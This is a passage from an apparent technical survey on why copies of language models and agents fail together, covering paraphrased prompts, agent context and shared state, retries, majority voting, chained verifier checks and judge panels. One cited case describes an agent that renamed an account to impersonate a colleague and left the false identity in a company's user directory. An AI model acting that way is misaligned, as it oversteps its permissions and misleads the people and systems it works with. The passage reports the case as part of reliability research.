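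Most leading models kept their accuracy when the airline benchmark's requests were reworded, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tools leave few ways to act on a request, whereas an agent searching the open web can start a different search and compound an early misunderstanding. If they are right, wording has more influence when an agent has more freedom, and paraphrases could then produce more varied attempts, including worse ones.

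Some of the rewordings changed the task. One GAIA example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase mentions France and asks about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. In an example from a stronger set of paraphrases, which the main results do not use, a customer with three checked bags instead says they will have "a few bags with me", three in total. An agent could reasonably ask whether those bags are for the cabin or the hold. The automatic clean-up, which removed formatting debris and very short outputs, would not catch such changes.

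### Wording and sampling in other studies

*Hidden Measurement Error* draws on earlier tests that used multiple prompts, including Sclar and colleagues' (2024) work on prompt formatting. More recent studies separate the effect of wording from the effect of sampling, but few of them measure failures.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) sampled models repeatedly under different prompts and scored the results. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in originality, and repeated sampling explained 11%. For fluency, meaning the number of ideas, the prompt explained 4% and sampling 34%. The choice of model accounted for much of the rest for both measures. Whether the prompt matters more than sampling can therefore depend on what the experimenter scores, even with the same models and tasks. Originality has no pass mark, so these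 shares cannot be used as correlations between failures.

The temperature at which experimenters compare wordings also affects how much wording seems to matter. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling variation with ten seeds and one wording, and wording variation with 30 wordings at temperature 0. Using temperature 0 keeps deliberate sampling out of the comparison, but it can exaggerate small effects. Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer, and at temperature 1 it fails in 45% of runs with one wording and 55% with another. The variance between the wordings is 0.0025. With greedy decoding, the model is always right with the first wording and always wrong with the second, so the variance is 0.25, a hundred times as large. A model can therefore look very sensitive to wording at temperature 0 even when paraphrasing would have little effect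 on copies that sample.

In stronger models, even the answers may change little when a prompt is truly reworded. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) tested several models on rephrased yes-or-no questions. Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini gave nearly the same answer across versions, while the answers of weaker models such as Llama 3.1 were closer to an even split. Pinhanez and colleagues found a similar contrast when they raised the temperature. Small models' mistakes varied, while larger models mostly kept making the same ones. When a strong model consistently gives a wrong answer, rephrasing the question will seldom correct it.

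This seems to conflict with the weak correlation within the families of *Humanity's First Exam*, but the yes-or-no test changed only the phrasing, while versions within a family also differed in their pictures and answers. A direct comparison would require making both kinds of change to the same tasks and running each version several times.

Prompts can also be reworded in many ways. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) distinguishes 26 types of paraphrase, including changes of vocabulary, grammar and sentence structure, and applies them to prompts for 120 tasks. Synonym swaps and complete rewrites could give quite different wording shares for the same model and tasks, so a measured share reflects the choice of paraphrases as well as the model.

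### When a second wording is worth using

Paraphrasing the prompt lowers the correlation between copies' failures whenever some wordings of the same task are harder than others. It does not reduce accuracy if the operator chose the original wording arbitrarily from the same pool.

Operators usually test their prompts, however, and using one good wording can reduce joint failures more than varying the wording. In the example with four wordings per task, suppose the operator has found a wording for each task that does not confuse the model. Two copies that both use these wordings fail only on the hard tasks. Their average failure rate is 10%, and they fail together 5% of the time, compared with 6.25% for copies with separately drawn wordings. Their failure correlation is 0.44, about three times that of copies with separately drawn wordings, but they fail together less often because the tested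 wordings eliminate the failures caused by confusing ones.

GPT-5.2's airline results illustrate how far the correlation between failures must fall to offset a loss of accuracy. Two runs with the original text would both fail about 33% of the time, calculated from an average failure rate of 39.7% and the sampling noise derived from the model's consistency score. Two paraphrased runs would each fail about 47% of the time, so the correlation would have to fall from 0.73 to about 0.43 to bring the joint failure rate back to 33%. GPT-5.5 showed no loss of accuracy on the same tasks, so any reduction in correlation would lower its joint failure rate.

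A careful paraphrase would probably lower GPT-5.2's performance by less than this. Rabanser and colleagues were imitating hurried users, so their main set included typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that no operator would add on purpose. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) comes closer to what an operator would want. It produces five paraphrases of each benchmark question, keeps the answer options in their original order and checks that the meaning is unchanged. Checking the meaning is especially important when copies vote, because copies that answer different questions can disagree without any of them being wrong.

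When many customers bring the same problem to one product, each describes it differently, so the model's failures should be less correlated across their conversations than reruns of one fixed request suggest. This variation doesn't help with the operator's system prompt, which is the same in every conversation.

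## Agent runs: context, tools and shared state

A chatbot answering a single question reads only the prompt and its own unfinished answer, but an agent works in a loop, and the text it reads grows as it acts. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. At each step, the model receives the task description, everything it has written so far and the result of every tool call. It then writes more text or calls another tool, and the software appends the outcome before the next step. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or runs out of time.

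An agent's context is the text it has accumulated during a run. Two copies that start from the same input may have quite different contexts after a few steps, so their outcomes can differ. But if every copy receives the same faulty instruction, document or tool result, they are likely to fail together.

### An early choice and a faulty page

Suppose an agent answers questions by searching a company's manuals. It opens with either a broad search or a narrow one, chosen at random with equal probability. The broad search suits half the questions and the narrow search suits the rest. A run fails 10% of the time if it opens with the suitable search and 50% otherwise. Every question then has the same failure probability, 30%, so two copies fail independently and both fail on 9% of questions.

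If a programmer makes every copy open with the broad search instead of choosing its opening at random, the average failure rate is still 30%. But the copies now make the same bad start on half of the questions. The failure probability p(x) is 50% on those questions and 10% on the rest, so both copies fail 13% of the time and the failure correlation ρ rises from 0 to 0.19.

If the opening is random again, but one question in ten depends on a page containing a wrong figure, every run on those questions fails, whichever search it opens with. The average failure rate rises to 37%. Five copies all fail on 10.2% of questions, compared with 0.7% if their failures were independent. Nearly all of those joint failures come from the faulty page.

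The errors that cause real agent runs to fail often occur early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median such error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

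Measuring how often agents repair early errors requires looking at successful runs as well as failed ones. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors, including some that succeeded. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, and in 20.6% of those where they recovered from none. One unlucky random draw can therefore cause an error without determining whether the run succeeds.

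Some shared failures come from the software around the model. Wang and colleagues searched the text of 58 failed runs of one system, Magentic-One. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the software then submitted a final answer that no agent wrote. Every copy behind the same filter can fail this way.

### Ten runs of a document-search agent

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026), Gupta, Bhatia and Li of Adobe studied a deployed agent that answers questions from product documentation. They ran each of 739 questions ten times with the same model, tools, documents and settings. For each question, they had identified one page that answers it, and they recorded whether each run retrieved that page.

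The agent retrieved the right page in 61.5% of runs. It found the page in all ten runs for 50.9% of questions (about 376) and in none for 30.6% (about 226). If every question had been equally hard, it would have found the page in all ten runs for about six questions, and it would almost certainly have found every page at least once.

Only 18.5% of questions had mixed results, which limits how large the sampling noise can be. The correlation between misses ranges from about 0.79 to 0.92, depending on how the hits fell within those questions. If one run misses the page, a second run misses it 87% to 95% of the time.

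A run can miss the listed page and still answer correctly, because another page may contain the same information. If the listed page is a poor choice for some question, all ten runs may do this. The correlation between wrong answers could therefore be lower than the correlation between misses.

Gupta and colleagues also compared all 33,255 pairs of answers to the same question. An AI judge found that the answers differed in 8,092 pairs, or 24%. For each of these, the researchers located the first step where the two runs acted differently, which was a retrieval step in 43.9% of the pairs. The most common difference was the number of searches the agent launched at once in its first round, which accounted for 20.1%. For example, when asked about one product's reporting features, one run launched four searches and another launched three, on partly different topics. In 18.0% of the pairs, the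 runs followed the same steps until they wrote the final answer.

The first difference between two runs may not be what made their answers differ. Gupta and colleagues traced only the pairs with different answers, so we don't know how often runs launch different numbers of searches and still agree. They suggest having such planning decisions determined by the question alone, but have not tested this. The search example shows a possible drawback, which is that copies with a fixed opening each behave more consistently but also fail together more often.

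### Randomness and unclear instructions in computer use

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and all ten times on about 36%.

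To measure the effect of token sampling, they ran three small open models at temperature 0 with software whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch.

| Model | One run succeeds, sampled → deterministic | All 3 runs succeed, sampled → deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% → 29.3% | 22.2% → 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% → 25.9% | 12.5% → 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% → 29.0% | 15.2% → 20.5% |

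Removing the randomness helped two models and hurt the third. If the deterministic runs had repeated exactly, each model would have succeeded in all three runs as often as in one. The remaining gaps between these two rates imply a failure correlation of at most 0.7 for Qwen and 0.8 for the other two. At least a fifth of the variance in outcomes therefore came from something other than token sampling. The desktop is a likely source, since a window that opens a moment later changes the next screenshot. Giving every run the same plan, written in advance from the instruction and the first screenshot, helped little further.

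Other experiments used larger models. Each cell below gives the success rate of a single run, followed by the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% / 45.4% | 70.2% / 61.2% | 50.8% / 35.7% |
| Desktop looks different in each run | 56.1% / 41.6% | 67.5% / 55.7% | 51.6% / 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 68.1% / 57.6% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 55.5% / 38.2% |
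| Clarified instructions and a shared plan | 71.0% / 61.8% | 71.3% / 63.2% | 56.7% / 43.5% |

Cosmetic changes to the desktop hardly affected the dependence between runs. With the original desktop, the share of tasks on which all three of Claude's runs succeeded was 27 percentage points higher than independence would predict from its average success rate. With varied desktops, the excess was 25 points. The excess for the other two models changed by similarly small amounts.

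Clearer instructions helped more. One OSWorld task asks the agent to add the researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet, using data from Google Scholar. The clarified version names the file, lists the six columns and specifies which citation figures to use. Clarifying the instructions lowered the failure rate by about a quarter for GPT-5 and a tenth for the other two models. The clarifications drew on the program that grades the task, so they removed only ambiguities that affected the score. An operator who doesn't know in advance how a result will be judged could not write such precise instructions.

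Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that removing randomness does not consistently improve reliability, while resolving ambiguity does. They tested removing randomness on small models and resolving ambiguity on large ones, so the results don't show which matters more for any one model. The results also don't show how much ambiguity contributes to joint failure. An unclear instruction makes copies fail together if they all misread it in the same way, but makes their results vary if each copy reads it differently.

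The shared plan in the last row came from an AI model that had compared successful and failed runs of the same task. The plan barely changed Kimi's average, but the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded rose from 38.2% to 43.5%. Kimi's failures were now concentrated on fewer tasks, as we would expect when copies follow the same guidance. The plan lowered both figures for Claude, so sharing it spread whatever was wrong with it to every run.

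### Differences between configurations and between reruns

Operators decide what to tell an agent, how long to let it run and which model to use. Wiedmann and colleagues tested 432 combinations of such settings on each of four scientific tasks, with five runs per combination. The agents had to find and use specialist models, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images or to predict how RNA molecules fold.

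In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. RNA folding was the least predictable task, with 61.7% of runs finishing and mixed results in most configurations. If the settings had made no difference and runs had failed independently, all five runs on this task would have failed to finish in 0.8% of configurations. They failed to finish in 6.7%, about eight times as many.

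Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and differences between reruns of the same configuration explained 53.9%. The first figure is an intraclass correlation, calculated from scores rather than failures. It does not apply to copies of one model, because the configurations included models of three sizes and the calculation pooled three tasks. The information given to the agent had the largest effect, ahead of the choice of model. Instructions that leave out something important can therefore worsen the results of every copy that receives them.

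The fourth task, a set of 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions, produced a shared failure that a division of variance would miss. The general model answered 96.7% correctly without tools, while AstroSage, a specialist model available to the agent, answered 67.1% correctly. Agents used AstroSage in 99.8% of runs, even when the instructions never mentioned it, and averaged 68.5%. Using AstroSage lowered the average score, but because almost every run did so, it added very little variance between configurations or between reruns.

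### Copies that share files or memory

In all the examples so far, runs were independent once the input was fixed. Suppose instead that two copies work on the same question and share a notes file. Each copy would fail 30% of the time on its own. The first saves its answer in the file. The second adopts that answer half the time and otherwise works out its own.

Each copy still fails 30% of the time, but the two now fail together 19.5% of the time instead of 9%. Their failures have a correlation of 0.5 even though the question is fixed. Knowing p(x) exactly would not reveal this correlation, because it comes from the file.

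Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent left a dangerous change in a simulated company's system. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply, without ever changing the name back. A second copy starting in the same system would find the false account and might write to it. Resetting the first agent's memory would not prevent this, because the error is in the company's user directory.

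*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an organisation's agents can fail together. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. Monoculture collapse requires no contact between agents and is compatible with conditional independence, which conformity bias violates. Keeping the agents apart would therefore prevent conformity bias but not monoculture collapse.

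A server's prefix cache can also connect runs, although its measured effect on correctness was small.

### A test for hidden shared conditions

Operators may not know what their runs share. As a simple check, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes comparing the observed pass^k with R^k, where R is the average success rate and R^k is the value expected if the runs were independent. The paper treats a large gap as a warning that the runs are correlated. A hidden condition that all k runs share raises pass^k above R^k and lowers pass@k below 1 − (1−R)^k, as varying difficulty does.

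In this test, the document-search agent found the right page in all ten runs for 50.9% of questions, compared with the 0.8% expected if the runs were independent. The gap could arise because some questions were harder than others, so it doesn't show that the runs shared a cache or any other state. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* lists task difficulty, a common prompt template and cache state as possible hidden conditions, and the test cannot tell them apart.

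Suppose system A succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 50% of the time on the other half, and its runs share nothing. All tasks are equally hard for system B, but its k runs on each task share a memory that has a 50% chance of containing a fault throughout those runs. System B succeeds 90% of the time without the fault and 50% of the time with it. Both systems succeed 70% of the time on average, and two runs on the same task both succeed 53% of the time, rather than the 49% expected if every run had an independent 70% chance of success. They also match for any other number of runs, because the success probability shared by a task's runs has the same distribution in both systems, so no calculation from the number of successes per task can distinguish them.

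An evaluator can tell them apart by running one task in many pairs, with the two runs in a pair sharing memory and each pair starting afresh. Difficulty is then the same for every pair. System A shows no gap on any single task, while with system B both runs still succeed in 53% of pairs. About 110 pairs would be enough for the expected gap to reach two standard errors. The evaluator has to record which runs were paired, because a total count of successes loses that information.

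A hidden condition of this kind can only raise pass^k above R^k. If pass^k falls clearly below R^k, the runs must be affecting one another in some other way. For example, two agents that try to book the last seat on a flight can each succeed half the time but never both succeed.

### Retries within one conversation

When an agent retries in the same conversation, its input includes the first attempt, so the retry formula for fresh copies does not apply.

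Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether earlier errors cause later ones. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. They rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model added the right amount, so an earlier wrong total did not automatically make the new answer wrong.

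Accuracy fell as the share of earlier errors rose, even in very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect when the history contained no errors. Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering stayed just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

Reasoning gives less protection when the context contains a failed solution to the same problem. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed 11 reasoning models a wrong solution and told them to check it before writing their own. Across four sets of competition mathematics problems, one wrong solution lowered average accuracy by about 33 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B, 3 for GPT-5 and 2 for Gemini 3 Pro. The stronger models were tested on only 60 problems, and GPT-5 did slightly better with the wrong solution than without it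 on one of the four sets.

Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not generally remove the effect. Cheng and colleagues also used a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Solutions written after seeing a failed attempt were closer to it in structure than solutions written without seeing it. A model that reads a failed attempt before retrying may therefore repeat the approach as well as the outcome.

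An error in the context can also make a model's samples nearly identical. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted randomly chosen wrong answers to multiple-choice questions as if the model had given them earlier. When the wrong answer was repeated ten times, Gemma 2 9B's 50 samples for each question all gave the same answer. The answers of the other six small models they tested also varied much less than before. Correct examples can reduce variation too. When the history contained the same working program five times, Claude Sonnet 4.6's 50 samples were identical for three of five coding problems. Copies that inherit such a history therefore produce nearly the same output, even with different random seeds.

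*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) estimates how much an agent could gain by retrying with an empty context. In its example, a first attempt succeeds 76.1% of the time, but a retry with the failed attempt in its context succeeds only 11.3% of the time, so at least one of three attempts succeeds 81% of the time. If every attempt started with an empty context and had a 76.1% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 99% of the time, about 21% more often.

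That calculation assumes a clean restart is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, but tasks that have failed once tend to be harder. If fresh runs had a failure correlation of 0.85, as GPT-6 Astra's did on office tasks, a clean retry would also succeed only 11.3% of the time. Measuring the effect of the context requires comparing clean restarts with continued conversations after the same failed runs.

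In the computer-use results, Claude completed 70.2% of tasks in a single attempt. When a message after each failure told it to try again, up to five times, it completed 73.2%. Across its three original, separate runs, it completed at least 74.7% of tasks at least once. Three fresh attempts therefore did slightly better than up to six connected ones, although changes left on the desktop by failed attempts may explain some of the difference. GPT-5 and Kimi gained more from the message, and their published figures don't show whether fresh runs would have done better.

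Feedback made connected retries more useful. When the message also explained what was wrong, Claude's completion rate rose to 77.4%. In *A-ProS* (2026), a programming system that received verdicts from an automatic judge solved 40.4% of problems when it kept the conversation and 29.8% when it did not. Keeping the conversation also reduced the share of retries that repeated the previous type of failure, from 41.8% to 11.8%. In *When to Intervene?*, agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 56.8% of later errors overall. A context that contains both a mistake and its correction can make the same mistake less damaging the next time.

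Clearing an agent's context does not help much when the task is beyond the agent. In a 40-run experiment on coding tasks, *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) found that clearing the context changed how runs failed but did not raise the success rate, which was 5% without clearing and 0% with it. There were too few successes to show which method is better.

According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), some developers keep failed actions in the context so that the model can see what went wrong, while others clear old tool results to save space. The right next step depends on the error. After a temporary fault, the agent should repeat the same call. If the error message includes a value that would work, the agent should call again with that value. If nothing the agent changes can make the call succeed, it should stop and tell the user.

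## Experiments that combine runs: voting, checking and redundant programs

If copies of a model choose between two answers, fail independently across inputs, and each fail less than half the time, a majority vote among enough copies will remove nearly every error. Voting is therefore an indirect test of independence. If extra votes stop reducing the error rate before it reaches zero, some inputs must be harder than others. A falling error rate is weaker evidence of independence, because voting can also correct every error when failures are correlated.

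### Condorcet's result and the voting floor

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result on majority voting in 1785. It applies when people vote independently between two answers, each with the same probability s of being right. As the group grows, the majority's error rate tends to zero if s is above one half and to one if s is below. With s at 60%, the majority is right 73% of the time in a group of nine and 98% of the time in a group of 101. Aksu shows that when s is above one half, the error rate of n votes is at most exp(−2n(s−½)²). To get the same bound on the error rate, voters who are right 51% of the time need a hundred times as many votes as voters who are right 60% of the time.

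Runs of one model meet Condorcet's conditions on any single input, because each fails with probability p(x) and they are independent once the input is fixed. With enough votes, the majority gets every input right where p(x) is below one half and every input wrong where p(x) is above it. Where p(x) is exactly one half, the result stays a coin toss. Averaged over inputs, the error rate tends to

P(p(x) > ½) + ½ P(p(x) = ½)

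Yi Liu (2026) derives this limit, the voting floor, in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*. If a model fails 55% of the time on one question in ten and 5% of the time on the rest, a single run fails on 10% of questions on average, and so does a majority vote over infinitely many runs.

Voting therefore removes sampling noise but not the differences between inputs. On any given input, a large panel of copies gives nearly the same answer every time, so a second large panel of the same model would fail on the same inputs as the first.

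When there are many possible answers, the most common one wins, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. If 40% of runs give the right number and the rest scatter over dozens of wrong numbers, a large vote will pick the right one. It will pick a wrong number if 45% of runs agree on that number and only 40% are right. The error rate that remains however many runs vote therefore depends on how often a wrong answer is more common than the right one, so self-consistent errors matter more than the total number of errors.

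Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed in *Large Language Monkeys* that a vote can miss right answers that some copies produce. They drew up to 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 answers, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried choosing an answer without knowing which was right, by majority vote or with models trained to score answers. Over the same range, the share of problems solved by the method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The copies failed differently, but on more than half the problems the right answer was too rare to win a vote.

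### The effective number of runs

A common way to express dependence is to ask how many independent runs would be as informative as the N runs in hand. Suppose N runs on one randomly chosen input have a failure correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

μ(1−μ) × (1 + (N−1)ρ) / N

The average of n independent runs has variance μ(1−μ)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of runs:

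n = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

With eight runs and a correlation ρ of 0.3, the effective number of independent runs is 8/3.1, or about 2.6. Adding runs can never raise it above 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here. At the correlation of 0.82 calculated for Claude Opus 5 on office tasks, the limit is 1.2.

The formula describes the precision of an average, not the accuracy of a vote, which depends on how many inputs have a p(x) above one half. The table below gives the error rate of a majority vote between two answers for three systems. All three have μ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.25, so a given number of votes has the same effective number in each.

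| Votes | Effective number | p(x) is 0.4 on half of inputs, 0 on the rest | p(x) is 1 on 5%, 0.2 on 75%, 0 on 20% | p(x) is 0.6 on 20%, 0.1 on 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 17.6% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 15.9% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| 9 | 3 | 13.3% | 6.5% | 14.7% |
| 101 | 3.9 | 1% | 5% | 19.6% |
| Endless | 4 | 0% | 5% | 20% |

In the left-hand system, p(x) is never above one half for any input, so enough votes eventually correct every error, although three votes help this system the least. In the middle system, voting cannot bring the error rate below ρ times that of a single run. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) gives an example with the same floor, in which a common shock sometimes gives all the parallel samples the same outcome. In the right-hand system, the error rate falls up to five votes and then rises, until voting with an unlimited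 number of runs is no better than a single run.

Yi Liu works out what an evaluator can conclude from two runs per question, which are enough to estimate μ and ρ. If μ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.25, a majority vote of three runs has an error rate between 11.6% and 17.6%, whatever the distribution of p(x). With an unlimited number of runs, the error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 31%. Two runs per question can therefore be enough to justify a small vote, but an evaluator can conclude little from them about a large one.

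When a single run is right with probability s, above one half, a majority vote of three runs is certain to beat one run only if the correlation between runs, ρ, is below 1 − 1/(2s). This threshold is 0.375 at 80% accuracy and never exceeds one half. Most of the correlations measured on agent and programming tasks are higher, so they don't guarantee that even a three-run vote will help, and the benefit has to be tested directly for those models. In tests on two sets of yes-or-no language questions, Yi Liu found some settings where voting was sure to gain more than half a percentage point and others with little to gain. One model was less accurate than another in single runs but more accurate after voting.

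### Voters with different strategies

If copies fail together because they approach a problem in the same way, giving each a different method should make their errors more varied. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested this in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize (AIMO 3), which gives a program five hours on one graphics processor to solve 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system ran eight copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at temperature 1 with different seeds. The copies could write and run code, and a weighted vote chose the final answer.

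When all eight copies had the same instructions, the system solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Nitarach then wrote three alternative instructions, which told the model to start with small cases, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem before solving it. Two mixtures that gave some copies the original instructions and divided the alternatives among the rest each scored 40. An equal mixture of all four sets of instructions scored 38.

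Nitarach concludes that more diversity made the results worse, but each mixture ran only once and all three scores lie within one standard deviation of the baseline. The experiment rules out a large gain but not a small gain or loss. The mixtures may have failed to improve the results partly because the alternatives were weaker. When all eight copies used the same alternative, the scores were 37, 39 and 36. A different method helps a vote only if it succeeds often enough on the problems the original gets wrong, and a weaker method also loses correct votes on problems the original would have got right.

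Nitarach's other explanation is that sampling at temperature 1 had already made the errors independent, leaving nothing for the instructions to add. The evidence is a set of 19 estimated correlations, all of them negative. They are an artefact of the formula, which estimates the success rate on a problem from the same N votes whose correlation it then measures. If a share v of the votes is right, the estimate is

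[v(Nv−1)/(N−1) − v²] / [v(1−v)] = −1/(N−1)

The share v cancels out, so eight votes always give −0.143 and three votes always give −0.5, however the model behaves. The calculation also leaves out every problem with unanimous votes, where dependence between copies would be most visible.

The competition's organisers reported that with 20 attempts per problem, the same model found the right answer at least once on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, six more than voting solved on average. Some of that difference comes from making 20 attempts instead of eight, and the rest comes from problems where a wrong answer outvoted the right one. Replacing the model with the smaller gpt-oss-20b lowered the average score to 31, a much larger effect than any change of instructions had.

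### Repeated checks by one model

Instead of voting, copies can check another copy's answer. If each check accepts 30% of wrong answers and the checks are independent, all five of five checks accept only about 0.24% of wrong answers (0.3^5). The checks are not independent if some wrong answers are more convincing than others.

In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) works out the consequences for a system that returns an answer only when every check accepts it. The checks are independent given the answer, but the probability of accepting a wrong answer varies between answers. In Han's main example, half the answers are right, the checks never reject a right answer, and two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

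| Checks | Returned answers that are wrong, if checks were independent | Returned answers that are wrong, with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Assuming independence understates the failure rate about 20-fold at five checks and about 3,000-fold at ten, because wrong answers that pass one check tend to be the convincing ones, which the next check is more likely to accept. The first check accepts 30% of the wrong answers. Of the wrong answers that reach them, the second check accepts 51% and the fifth accepts 74%.

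If the checker always accepts certain wrong answers, extra checks eventually stop helping. Suppose these make up a tenth of all wrong answers, and half of all answers are wrong. Then at least 9% of the returned answers are wrong, no matter how many checks are run.

Adding checks can also make the returned answers less accurate if the checker sometimes rejects right answers. A right answer that passes each check 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of passing twenty, while a wrong answer that the checker never catches passes them all. In an example where checks accept right answers 67% of the time on average, 69% of returned answers are right after one check, 79% after five and 62% after twenty.

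Han's figures come from formulas and simulated data, and they assume a mathematically convenient curve for how convincing the wrong answers are, so the size of the effect could be quite different for a real checker. Evidence from real models suggests an effect in the same direction. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of their own errors, although they caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

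*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared two statistical methods on repeated judgments by real models, one treating the judgments as independent and the other allowing for correlation, with human labels as the standard. The first method underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, with a median shortfall of 0.31. Its uncertainty intervals for wrongly accepted answers did not contain the value calculated from human labels in any of the 42 settings, and on one benchmark they were about twelve times narrower than the second method's. The second method still had a median error of 0.13, so allowing for correlation does not make a model's judgments of itself a substitute for labelled data.

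### Nine judges worth about two votes

Operators who distrust copies of one model often use a panel of different models instead. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common label among 100 people.

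The panel had nine judges, and the errors of any two had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while Kohli's independence model predicted fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two related sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

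Some of this shared error comes from ambiguous sentences, where a judge can be marked wrong for choosing a reading that many people share. Ambiguity doesn't explain all of it, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Rewording the question or raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 barely changed the effective number of votes. Asking the judges to reason in writing before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

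Two judges from the same developer were only slightly more alike than two from different developers, with average correlations differing by about 0.05. The three most similar pairs, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each combined judges from different developers. Kohli did not test panels made of copies of one judge. At temperature 0, nine copies would mostly repeat each other and be worth little more than one vote. Nine different models may therefore still be better than nine copies, though their gain over a single judge is small for nine times the cost.

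### Programs written separately from one specification

Long before language models existed, software engineers tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without contacting one another. Each program had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The result supported Eckhardt and Lee's theory that some inputs are harder for everyone.

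Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and each configuration wrote one program. Forty-eight programs passed a screen of 200 test cases and were then tested on the million inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence. Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Programs in all three languages and from several agents contained this error. *Builder,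 Defender, Breaker* mentions a second repetition from 2026 in which joint failure was also substantial.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. The other 47 programs failed on an average of about 173 inputs.

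The published totals also suggest that one shared fault caused nearly all the failures that remained after voting. Eighteen programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs each, and the worst panels of three failed on 419. At least two of those 18 programs appear in 31% of the possible panels of three. If all 18 fail on the same 419 inputs, the average panel fails on 131 inputs, which matches the measured result. Under the same assumption, panels of five would still average about 111 failures. Larger panels would eventually outvote the faulty programs, which make up fewer than half of the total.

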